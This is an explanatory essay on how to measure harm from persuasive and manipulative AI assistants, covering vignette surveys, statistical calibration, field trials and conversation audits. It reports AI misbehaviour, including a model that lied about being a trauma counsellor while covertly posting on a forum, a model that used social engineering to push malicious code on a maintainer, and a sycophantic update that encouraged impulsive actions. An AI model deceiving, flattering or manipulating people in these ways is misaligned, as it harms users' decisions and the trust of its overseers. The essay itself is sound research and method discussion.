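A sentence or two a month is unlikely to change opinions on basic income much, but feelings about the assistant itself can develop in every conversation, whatever the topic. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on these feelings by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

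For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. Researchers adjusted the internal activity of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The warm versions expressed emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed interest in the user. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

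In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points, because participants had come to find the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the cold ones more so. Over the month, participants reported increasing sadness at the end of their conversations, which the researchers call separation distress. It was about 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster with them.

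The increase in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steadily growing attachment. Participants' feeling that the AI understood them, another sign of attachment, declined. The trial also included a small behavioural test, in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Forty-four per cent did, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as in the single-conversation trial. But on average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking version of the AI than to a cold one.

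Month-long use differed most clearly from a single session in its effect on interest in AI companionship. After a month, people with a relationship-seeking AI were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. This comparison is only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. A month with a relationship-seeking AI did not detectably improve emotional health or social life.

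Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and four weekly ratings of sadness are a noisy basis for classifying individuals.

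This trial measured something that might make people easier to manipulate, but not their susceptibility itself, because nobody tried to sell them anything or change a particular decision. It still shows that a short experiment can be wrong in both directions, since a first session would have overstated how appealing a friendly AI remains and missed the growing demand for its company. The experiments with clingy farewells used chats of 15 minutes or less, and someone who has talked to an AI companion every day for a year might find the same plea much harder to refuse.

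Memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes here too, although it made the AI seem more like a friend. Participants who used a relationship-seeking version without memory still felt it was tailored to them, so warmth may provide some of the same benefits as knowing the user.

### A warning from research on nudges

Research on nudges shows that attention, dose and trust may not explain every gap between experiments and everyday life. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies in the United States. The average nudge raised take-up of the encouraged behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials but only 1.4 points in the government trials.

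Selective publication accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference between nudges' effects in academic studies and their effects elsewhere, and most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves. The difference is therefore not good evidence that nudges lose most of their effect outside academic research. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 2 points, and a small trial estimates this with a standard error of 3. Only an estimate of about 6 points or more would be statistically significant, so if journals publish only significant successes, every published trial will report at least about three times the true effect.

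Publication bias can't explain the gap that Velez and colleagues found, because both their estimates come from one preregistered study. It could explain some of the contrast between the wider literature on AI persuasion and the lack of visible effects outside those studies. It is less likely to explain the results of large preregistered experiments, such as the one in which Claude raised more money than professional fundraisers. The smaller studies of manipulative tactics are more doubtful, since a study with 100 or 200 participants can detect only fairly large effects.

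### Is real influence harder than experiments suggest?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites cost estimates by Chen and colleagues that fit this argument. With the expense of reaching people included, persuading one voter cost between $48 and $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. A chatbot conversation itself costs almost nothing, so the modest saving suggests that most of the expense lies in getting people to talk to it.

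The 2026 US midterm elections provide some evidence that effects found in experiments may not persist in everyday use. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that sent chatbot messages to voters. Only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one targeted voter in 300. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and many other things affect an election.

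Experiments may understate what AI can do because researchers have to behave ethically. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares two tests of GPT-4o. In OpenAI's test, people rated arguments written in the style of a debate forum, and the model did better than about 78 per cent of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the model post on the forum itself, it outperformed 98 per cent of users at changing minds. Its posts included lies, such as a claim to be a trauma counsellor. But the first test measured quality ratings and the second measured changed minds, so comparing them does not show how much the lying helped. Linch still gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the real world than to the experiments.

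A better reply is that Simon's argument applies mainly to outsiders trying to reach people who would rather be left alone. People who already use an assistant are paying attention to it and often ask it what to do. Simon also defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect, and treats deception separately. We can infer little about a false deadline from the difficulty of winning a political argument, because a false deadline works best on someone who doesn't stop to think.

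Some manipulation also needs to work on only one person. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering to try to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. An average effect across thousands of people would be almost irrelevant to the harm in such a case.

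The reply shows only that scarce attention protects people less in some uses than in others, not that everyday manipulation is common or effective. Scarce attention probably protects people fairly well from an assistant with an opinion about basic income, but it offers much less protection to someone who has just asked the assistant how to spend $240.

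## Can vignette results be corrected, and what can they establish on their own?

Live experiments are slow and expensive, and some would harm participants, so researchers would like to keep using vignettes and correct the errors. They can try to improve the answers during the survey or adjust them afterwards using measurements of real behaviour. Economists developed most of the survey techniques for questions about spending, where people usually say yes too often. People may instead say no too often when asked whether they would give in to manipulation, and several of the techniques would then make the error larger.

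### Corrections made during the survey

In the most widely used technique, cheap talk, people first read a script that describes hypothetical bias, suggests reasons for it and asks them to answer as they would in real life. Penn and Hu (2019) combined 67 studies in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* and found that such scripts lower stated values by about 20 per cent on average. The scripts work better where the bias is larger. Xhakollari and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and found that the scripts differed widely in length, wording and effectiveness, and that most articles did not make the script available.

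Surveys that use some kind of correction come closer to real behaviour. In *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (2019), an earlier version of their meta-analysis, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues report that stated values averaged 2.52 times real ones without a correction and 1.42 times with one. The medians were 1.58 and 1.08. Researchers who correct for bias may also be more careful in other ways, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

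Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 56 tests of ten types of correction. About half the tests had no real choices to compare with and treated a fall in stated values as a success, which is reasonable only if people are known to overstate them.

Suppose 20 per cent of real users subscribe to the budgeting service after a manipulative pitch, but only 12 per cent of vignette readers say they would. A script warning that people exaggerate what they would buy would push the 12 per cent lower. Reversing the script to warn that people underestimate their own susceptibility may not help, because in the advertising experiment described earlier, students who read that everyone is vulnerable still tended to make an exception for themselves.

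Even where people do overstate, a script may correct the level of behaviour without correcting the estimated effect of a tactic. In the earlier invented example, false urgency raised stated subscriptions from 40 to 52 per cent and real ones from 10 to 16 per cent. If a script cut both stated figures by a fifth, the estimated effect of urgency would fall from 12 points to about 10, still well above the real 6. The ratio of stated subscriptions with urgency to those without it would stay at 1.3, while the real ratio is 1.6.

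Another technique asks people how certain they are and counts an uncertain yes as a no. Haghani and colleagues cite a study by Champ and colleagues (1997) in which stated donations exceeded real ones overall, but not significantly among people who were very certain of their answer. They also report that researchers disagree about how to use certainty ratings and that the wrong method can increase the bias. The technique can only turn yes into no, so it can't help with manipulation vignettes if the errors come from people who are confident that they would resist.

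Making answers consequential has a firmer theoretical basis. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) sets out conditions under which people do best by answering truthfully. They must care about the outcome, vote yes or no on a single project, and be required to pay if it goes ahead. A yes vote must also make the project more likely to go ahead.

Vossler and colleagues tested a version of this with votes on planting rows of trees on farmland in Quebec. Three groups voted under different rules, and their votes could cost them real money. A fourth group paid nothing but knew that policymakers would see the results. The three paying groups valued the projects about equally. The fourth group's values differed significantly from theirs, unless the analysis included only people who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy. The researchers did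 not randomly assign that belief, so the people who held it may have differed in other ways.

The question "Would you give in to this pitch?" doesn't meet these conditions, because readers gain nothing by predicting their own behaviour correctly. Telling them that a regulator will use their answers could even distort those answers, since someone who wants false deadlines banned has a reason to claim they would fall for one. Researchers could instead charge a few randomly chosen readers for the service if they say yes. Readers would then have a reason to take the choice seriously, but they would still be studying a pitch made to somebody else.

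Haghani and colleagues report that some health economists give people extra time to think, which has lowered stated values by up to about 40 per cent. Extra time would be a poor choice for studying a false deadline, which works by rushing people. Asking participants what other people would do is more promising. In a grocery shopping study that Haghani and colleagues describe, this reduced the gap between hypothetical choices and actual purchases but did not close it.

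The remaining option is to hide the tactic in a realistic transcript. Participants could read a whole conversation about a household budget, with the false deadline in one sentence near the end, and then answer several questions about what they would do next. This would reduce the disclosure problem, but not when the tactic is a hidden sponsor that leaves no trace in the text.

Realism may help more when it concerns the reader's own circumstances. Haghani and colleagues describe a study by Chiu and Guevara (2019) that based hypothetical choices on journeys commuters had actually made. Its estimates of the value of travel time were statistically indistinguishable from those based on real choices, whereas standard hypothetical questions gave values that were too low. A vignette could similarly start from the reader's own budget. But very few such tests exist, and most people know far less about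 how they respond to flattery than commuters know about their journeys.

### Statistical calibration

Calibration accepts that the answers are wrong and measures by how much. Everyone answers the vignette, and researchers also observe the real behaviour of a random subsample. Then:

Corrected estimate = average vignette answer for everyone + average of (real behaviour − vignette answer) in the subsample

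Suppose 5,000 people read about the manipulative pitch and 12 per cent say they would subscribe. The researchers randomly choose 300 of them to use a real assistant that makes the same pitch. In this smaller group, 11 per cent had said they would subscribe, but 20 per cent do. The gap is 9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 12 + 9 = 21 per cent.

Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference and use it to correct a model's predictions. In this example, people's own answers take the place of those predictions. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula for averages since the 1970s. The formula gives the right answer on average, however bad the predictions are, because it uses the subsample to measure their error.

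The estimate is 21 per cent and not simply the 20 per cent observed because the subsample contained slightly too few people who said yes. Adding the whole of that one-point shortfall makes sense only if saying yes is a nearly perfect guide to subscribing. A refinement that Mozer describes gives the vignette answers a weight that depends on how well they predict behaviour:

Weighted estimate = real rate in the subsample + weight × (vignette rate for everyone − vignette rate in the subsample)

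If answers and behaviour correlated at 0.28, as in the Hungarian study of data donation, the best weight here would be about 0.35. The table compares the methods on that assumption.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Real behaviour of the 300 people only | 20% | 15.5 to 24.5 |
| Simple calibration | 21% | 16 to 26 |
| Weighted calibration | 20.3% | 16 to 24.7 |

Simple calibration gives slightly less precise estimates than using the real measurements alone, and weighted calibration gives barely more precise ones. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) gives a rule for the potential gain. If predictions explain a share R² of the variation in behaviour, combining them with n real measurements gives about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) real measurements alone. A correlation of 0.28 gives an R² of about 0.08, so 300 measurements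 would be as precise as about 325. Calibration therefore removes the vignette's bias mostly by relying on the real measurements. Thousands of vignette answers add little for a tactic that researchers have already tested on a few hundred people.

### When calibration fails

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) list the method's main assumptions in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. The people whose behaviour researchers measure must come from the same population as everyone else, and the data used to make the predictions must be complete, which here means that everyone has answered the vignette. If researchers train a model to turn answers into predictions, they must train it on data from other people, or the estimates will look more precise than they are.

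The random subsample is the hardest of these to achieve, because researchers can choose 300 people at random but can't make them all use the assistant. If trusting people accept more often, the measured gap will be skewed toward theirs, and inviting more people in the same way won't fix it. Researchers also have to measure the real outcome they care about. Calibrating to purchases in a 15-minute session doesn't show how many people would still be paying a year later.

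Answering the vignette may also change what people do later. Someone who has read about a false deadline may recognise the next one, and someone who has said they would refuse may do so to be consistent. If these effects lowered real subscriptions in the subsample from 20 to 15 per cent, the corrected estimate would be 12 + (15 − 11) = 16 per cent instead of 21.

MarketingProfs' *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior* recommends keeping a control group that never answers the question and checking whether it behaves differently. Researchers can instead measure behaviour first, as Forster and Neugebauer did with German employers. But people who have already encountered the assistant's false deadline may answer the vignette differently, especially if the researchers have told them about the deception.

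To estimate a tactic's effect, researchers must also correct each version of the pitch separately. Suppose the figures above are for a pitch with a false deadline. For an honest pitch, 14 per cent say they would subscribe, both in the full sample and in a subsample of the same size as before, but only 10 per cent of the subsample do. Correcting each version separately gives 21 and 10 per cent, an effect of 11 points. Pooling the subsamples gives an average gap between actual and stated subscriptions of (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5 points. Adding 2.5 to both vignette figures gives 14.5 and 16.5 per cent, so the deadline appears to reduce subscriptions by 2 points, as it did before the correction. Mozer proves that measuring more people does not reduce this kind of bias.

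### Applying a correction to a new tactic

Calibration would save much more effort if researchers could measure the gap for one tactic and apply it to others, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this. In the earlier invented example, 52 per cent of readers said they would subscribe after false urgency and 16 per cent did, a gap of 36 points. For flattery, 46 per cent said they would. Subtracting 36 predicts that 10 per cent would subscribe, the same as with no tactic, so flattery would appear harmless even though 22 per cent actually subscribed.

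Gaps probably differ in this way because readers can see a deadline on the page but can't feel flattered by praise for someone else. A correction may also fail when the model changes, because a new model may use the same tactic more skilfully or switch to another. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues point out that even an ordinary nudge, such as a message about what other people do, can work in one setting and fail with a different population, time or method of delivery.

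Researchers could test several tactics both ways and use the spread of the gaps to show how uncertain a new prediction is. Suppose that, for five tactics, the real effect minus the vignette effect is −6, 1, 2, 4 and 9 percentage points. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 5.4. If a sixth tactic has an effect of 8 points in a vignette, the corrected estimate is 10. Its 95 per cent prediction range is

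10 ± 2.78 × 5.4 × √(1 + 1/5), or about −6.5 to 26.5 points

The 2.78 is the standard multiplier for a sample of five. This range doesn't show whether the tactic works, and it holds only if the sixth tactic is similar in kind to the other five. With 50 paired tactics and the same spread, the range would still be about 11 points either side, because the gaps vary from tactic to tactic. A correction based on the five field studies of nudges would have a similar problem.

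### What vignettes can measure directly

None of this matters when researchers want to know the judgment itself. Forster and Neugebauer write that researchers first developed factorial surveys to measure attitudes and moral judgments. They cite a review of 441 such experiments, 45 per cent of which aimed to approximate actual behaviour, an aim that has become more common since 2010.

A vignette can show which conduct people consider manipulative. Researchers could vary whether the assistant lies, who sponsors it, and whether the user is lonely or in debt, then estimate how much each feature changes readers' judgments. These judgments would not settle what manipulation is, because many people might overlook a tactic that a philosopher or a court would condemn. But a company can use a vignette to learn whether its customers would object to a hidden sponsor. The results still depend on the sample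 and the wording, and some readers may give the answer that sounds respectable rather than the one they believe.

Vignettes can also measure what people would consent to, but someone may accept a flattering assistant because they wrongly believe that flattery doesn't work on them. To check for this, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the readers how large the tactic's effect was in a live experiment. If far fewer of these readers consented, the other readers' consent probably depended on a mistake.

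Readers can also compare forms of disclosure, such as a notice at the start of the chat, a label beside the sponsored sentence or a message before payment. In this case, researchers could reasonably tell them that a regulator will see the results, because the question is about policy and readers have a stake in the answer. Their preferences would not show which notice protects people. Many might choose a general warning at the start, but a general warning did not protect people who used a biased writing assistant.

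Vignettes are also useful for screening. A developer with 40 tactics to investigate could use vignettes to choose eight for live testing. Testing only those eight could miss effective ones, since the companion-app message that kept people chatting longest was also the one that annoyed scenario readers least. The developer should also test a random eight of the 32 rejected tactics. If two of those proved effective, the vignettes probably missed about eight in all, though with such a small sample the true number could be much higher or lower.

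Finally, some harms are too serious to cause in an experiment, such as having an assistant talk a patient out of taking medication or a pensioner out of their savings. Forster and Neugebauer note that factorial surveys are ethically safer than field experiments because they don't require deception. Researchers can describe such a conversation and ask readers whether they would recognise the danger, whom they would tell and what help they would want. But they can't use the answers to estimate how many people would be harmed, and they can't calibrate the answers because that would require causing the harm in a subsample.

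### A paired validation study

Wachner and colleagues had participants either imagine or actually face the same request, and a similarly simple design could provide the missing comparison between vignettes and real use. To test an AI assistant, researchers could recruit people who want help with a budget, give everyone $40 and randomly assign them to three groups.

| Group | What participants do | Outcome |
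|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Read a transcript | Say whether they would subscribe |
| Live chat, stated choice | Talk to the assistant | Say whether they would subscribe |
| Live chat, real choice | Talk to the assistant | Spend $20 on a month's subscription or keep the money |

Within each group, half the participants would get an honest pitch and half would get the same pitch with a false deadline. The assistant could talk freely about the budget but would deliver the pitch word for word. The scenario group would read transcripts from pilot conversations, ending with the same pitch. Comparing this group with the live-chat group that only states a choice would show the effect of reading instead of taking part. Comparing the two live-chat groups would show the effect of real stakes.

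All three groups should face the same yes-or-no decision. Forster and Neugebauer note that guides to factorial surveys recommend a likelihood scale, while most real decisions have only two outcomes. All participants should also read the same description of the study, because people who expect manipulation are better at spotting it. More people will probably abandon a long chat than a short transcript, so researchers should report dropouts in every group and count anyone who leaves the real-choice group as not subscribing. Afterwards, researchers should explain the deception and refund anyone who paid.

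The main result would be the deadline's effect in the scenario minus its effect on real purchases, and estimating it takes a large sample. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, urgency adds 12 points to stated subscriptions and 6 to real ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 6-point difference between those two effects, researchers would need about 1,560 people for each pitch in each of the two groups, or 6,200 in total. The live group with stated choices would add another 3,100. Detecting the real effect on its own would take only about 1,000 people, so researchers interested in just one tactic would do better to skip the vignette and measure behaviour.

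Validation is worth the expense only if the results help predict other cases. Researchers should repeat the comparison with several tactics and at least two models, but hold some tactics back. They should publish predictions for those tactics, based on the corrected vignettes, before testing them on real users. The predictions should have to be more accurate than a simple baseline that uses no vignette data and gives every new tactic the average real effect of the tactics already tested.

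## Which study designs would credibly measure harm from deployed assistants?

A paired validation study would show how well vignettes predict purchases, but not how much harm an assistant does to the people who already use it. That question has a different estimand, the total loss that a manipulative behaviour causes among a product's users over a stated period:

Expected harm = number of users × chance of exposure × change in harmful acts caused by exposure × loss per act

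Suppose a budgeting assistant has 1,000,000 users and shows 2 per cent of them a false midnight deadline over a year. The deadline raises the share of those 20,000 people who buy an unneeded subscription by 3 percentage points, which adds 600 purchases. If each purchase costs the buyer £50, the harm is £30,000. A vignette study's estimate of 15 points would imply 3,000 extra purchases and £150,000 of harm, five times too much. A fivefold error in the exposure rate would change the total by the same factor, because the terms are multiplied together.

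The chance of exposure has to be per user, not per conversation. The change in harmful acts depends on what the assistant would have done instead, such as making an honest pitch or saying nothing. The loss should be net of refunds and the subscription's value to the buyer.

Multiplying averages can mislead if people who are easier to influence also lose more per purchase. Suppose a tenth of the exposed users are vulnerable. The deadline raises their purchase rate by 12 percentage points, and each purchase costs them £275. For everyone else, the figures are 2 points and £25. The averages across all exposed users are still 3 points and £50, but the total harm is now £75,000, of which £66,000 falls on the vulnerable users. Researchers therefore need the average loss among people who bought because of the tactic, which here is £125.

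The formula covers only outcome harm, so researchers should report the 20,000 exposures separately as a measure of process harm.

No single design supplies every term. The table compares five that researchers could use on assistants already in use.

| Design | What it identifies | Main threat | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised assistants used for weeks with consent | Effect of a chosen behaviour on volunteers | Volunteers differ from ordinary users | Universities and public institutes |
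| Provider trial that withholds a behaviour from some users | Effect of that behaviour on the product's real users | The provider chooses the outcomes and what to publish | The provider, or outsiders with access |
| Staggered model update | Combined effect of everything the update changed | Other events at the same time, if the order isn't random | The provider |
| Randomised break from use | Net effect of having the assistant at all | Participants know they are abstaining | Universities and public institutes |
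| Conversation audit linked to later outcomes | How often a behaviour occurs and what happens afterwards | No random assignment, and people drop out | The provider, or researchers with donated chats |

### Counting exposure in real conversations

The largest published audit of this kind comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Disempowerment is broader than manipulation. When Claude risked distorting beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what users already thought, and users often sought that agreement.

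Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to mention it.

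Classification errors could also inflate the figures. The classifier came within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale, so a conversation that people rated "moderate" and the classifier rated "severe" would count as agreement. Even small error rates matter when the behaviour is rare. The 0.076 per cent corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of them would be false alarms.

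The figures also don't show how many users were exposed. If each conversation carried an independent 0.076 per cent risk, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 20 per cent chance of at least one severe case in that year. But the risk varies by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. A small group of users may therefore account for many of the cases.

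An audit also cannot show what the assistant caused. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that the arguments' effect depends on who reads them and what that person already believes. User ratings are no substitute for measuring that effect, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of approving ratings than average.

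Outsiders who can't see real conversations can send an assistant test messages, but they need to test the product that people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the ordinary chat interface with the API, which software developers use to reach the same model. In one set of tests, ChatGPT-5.3 showed moral sycophancy (roughly, siding with the user on moral questions) in 45 per cent of cases in the chat interface and 20.4 per cent through the API. Results can also change within months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 through the API in August and October. In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the balance had reversed by a similar factor. If an audit doesn't record the date, version and means of access, readers may not be able to tell whether its results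 apply to the assistant people use now.

To estimate losses, researchers have to connect conversations to what happened to users afterwards. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and MIT, combined automatic classification of more than 3 million conversations with surveys of over 4,000 users. In a separate trial, it compared 31,857 conversations with participants' self-reported well-being. These methods are useful for measuring loneliness or dependence, but a study of financial manipulation would need spending records.

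Independent researchers usually depend on users to donate their chats. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 of 1,131 Character.AI users donated theirs. People may write differently if they know researchers will read their messages, so *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked for permission only at the end of the study.

Studies lose still more people at follow-up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom 439, or 37 per cent, answered again about a year later. The analysis used a Heckman correction, which adjusts the results using a model of who returns, but no adjustment can fully make up for so many missing people. Suppose 10 per cent of those who returned had lost money because of a chatbot. Without assumptions about those who did not return, the rate in the original group could be anywhere from about 4 to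 67 per cent.

### Isolating what the assistant causes

Researchers can give volunteers different versions of an assistant and follow them for weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the trial that supplied those 31,857 conversations. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT in text or voice versions and for different kinds of conversation, while the researchers tracked loneliness, time with other people, dependence and problematic use. A study of manipulation could use the same design with honest and manipulative versions, as the eight-week study of covert argument did for political opinions. But researchers would randomly assign only the version, not how much people used it, so if heavy users lost more money than light users, that would not prove heavy use caused the losses.

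Providers can run much larger trials on real customers. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales chatbot made by Tannenbaum's own company. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to no chatbot, a general-purpose model or Javo, and some sites also had a human-chat group. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 per cent compared with no chatbot (95 per cent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9).

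Several features of this trial would suit a study of harm. It counted everyone assigned to a chatbot, including visitors who never opened it, so differences in who chose to chat couldn't bias the main result. Returning visitors always got the same version. Revenue excluded refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial ended, so it more closely reflected the purchases customers chose to keep.

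But the extra revenue doesn't show that visitors were harmed. Some may have found what they wanted, and returns and complaints stayed within limits set in advance. The websites also checked the chatbots' statements about prices and discounts before displaying them, which would probably have blocked a false deadline. The trial is better evidence about selling than about manipulation, and a vendor had an obvious interest in the result.

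It also withheld the whole chatbot, whereas a study of manipulation should withhold one behaviour. Tannenbaum's comparison of Javo with the general-purpose model came closer to this, because it changed only the model and kept the same greeting, tools and instructions. Among visitors who chatted, purchases and other conversions were 21.6 per cent higher with Javo. Comparing only people who chat can undo random assignment, but the identical greeting makes that less of a concern in this case.

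Companies other than chatbot vendors also run trials on this scale. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes field experiments in which an online retailer gave only some users AI features. One experiment, on product descriptions, included 4.8 million consumers.

Approval and usage are poor outcomes for a study of manipulation, even in a large trial, because successful manipulation can increase both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In a small randomised test before the launch, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

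The same update shows how researchers could learn from changes to a model. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. If the update increased impulsive purchases, they should have risen and then fallen around those dates. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of such an effect, and any estimate based on this episode would be weak. The release took only two days, so there was soon no group of users without the update to compare against, and a few days is too short to find out who regretted a purchase.

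A stepped-wedge design solves the first problem by introducing a change to different groups at different times, in random order. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) considers this design among other options. Suppose a quarter of users receive an update each week. In the first week, the share of users making a purchase they later cancel rises from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent in the updated group and from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent among those still waiting. The estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 percentage points. This estimate covers the whole update, which may contain many changes. OpenAI's update changed memory, the use of feedback and other features, each of which had looked beneficial individually.

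A randomised break measures the effect of losing access altogether. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users $40 a week to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased contact with other people, but had no significant effect on emotional state or wider psychological well-being.

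These results don't show that ChatGPT manipulated anyone. Most participants used it mainly for practical tasks, and some said they asked friends or colleagues for help instead during the break. The study measured the assistant's net effect, so it could miss harm from a false deadline if the assistant also saved people money.

Loneliness was still lower two weeks after the break, by 0.16 standard deviations, but by then only 442 participants remained, 76 per cent of the long-break group and 66 per cent of the short-break group. The later estimate could be wrong if the people who left one group were lonelier than those who left the other. The reduction during the break was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, so results from established users may not apply to new ones.

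### How many people a study needs

The effects of a single behaviour may be small, and small effects require large samples. For a yes-or-no outcome with rates p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, a standard approximation is

People per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor of 7.85 is set to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

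| Rate of harmful purchases | Difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 20 points | 60 |
| 10% to 13% | 3 points | 1,770 |
| 10% to 11% | 1 point | 14,700 |
| 10% to 10.06% | 0.06 points | 3.9 million |

A trial of 981 people divided into two groups could reliably detect a rise from 10 to about 16 per cent, but would probably miss the 3-point effect in the opening example. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that the deadline was harmless.

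In the last row, only 2 per cent of users are exposed, so a 3-point effect on them is an average effect of just 0.06 points across all users. A provider that compared all its users would need nearly 8 million of them. It could instead randomise at the moment when the assistant is about to use the deadline, showing the deadline to half of those users and an honest message to the other half. It would then need only 1,770 people in each group, or about 177,000 users in all at a 2 per cent exposure rate. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial assistant unless the company lets them.

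### Rare harm and vulnerable users

Severe harm can be too rare for even a large trial to detect. If it affects one user in 10,000 and an assistant doubles the rate, detecting the increase takes about 235,000 people per group. A small study that finds no cases doesn't rule out severe harm. If none of 1,000 participants is severely harmed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 1,000, so the number of severe cases among 20,000 exposed users could be as high as 60.

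Researchers can instead use a case-control design, which compares people who have suffered the harm, such as those who reported losing their savings, with similar users who have not. They would check whether the manipulative behaviour appears more often in the victims' chat records. This design needs hundreds of people instead of hundreds of thousands. It provides weaker evidence of causation, because the victims may already have been in difficulties when they turned to the assistant. Researchers would also need an outside estimate of how common the harm is to calculate the total.

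A trial could also struggle to include enough vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. If the same proportion applied to users, a trial would have to recruit about 531,000 people per group to include 1,770 who were severely vulnerable. Deliberately recruiting a higher proportion of these users and weighting the results would be far cheaper.

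It is hard to justify recruiting the people most at risk of harm for experiments that involve deception, so they are often missing from the studies that could measure that harm. Shen and colleagues, for example, limited their hidden-aim conversations to non-extreme harms. A trial that withholds an existing behaviour from half the participants is easier to defend, because it protects that half and exposes the rest to nothing new. But once the provider has good evidence that the behaviour is harmful, the trial is no longer defensible, since the provider should stop using the behaviour on everyone.

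Researchers should also name the subgroups they will examine before seeing the results. If they test 20 subgroups for an effect that doesn't exist, they should expect about one false positive at the 5 per cent significance level.

### The covert Reddit experiment and its lessons

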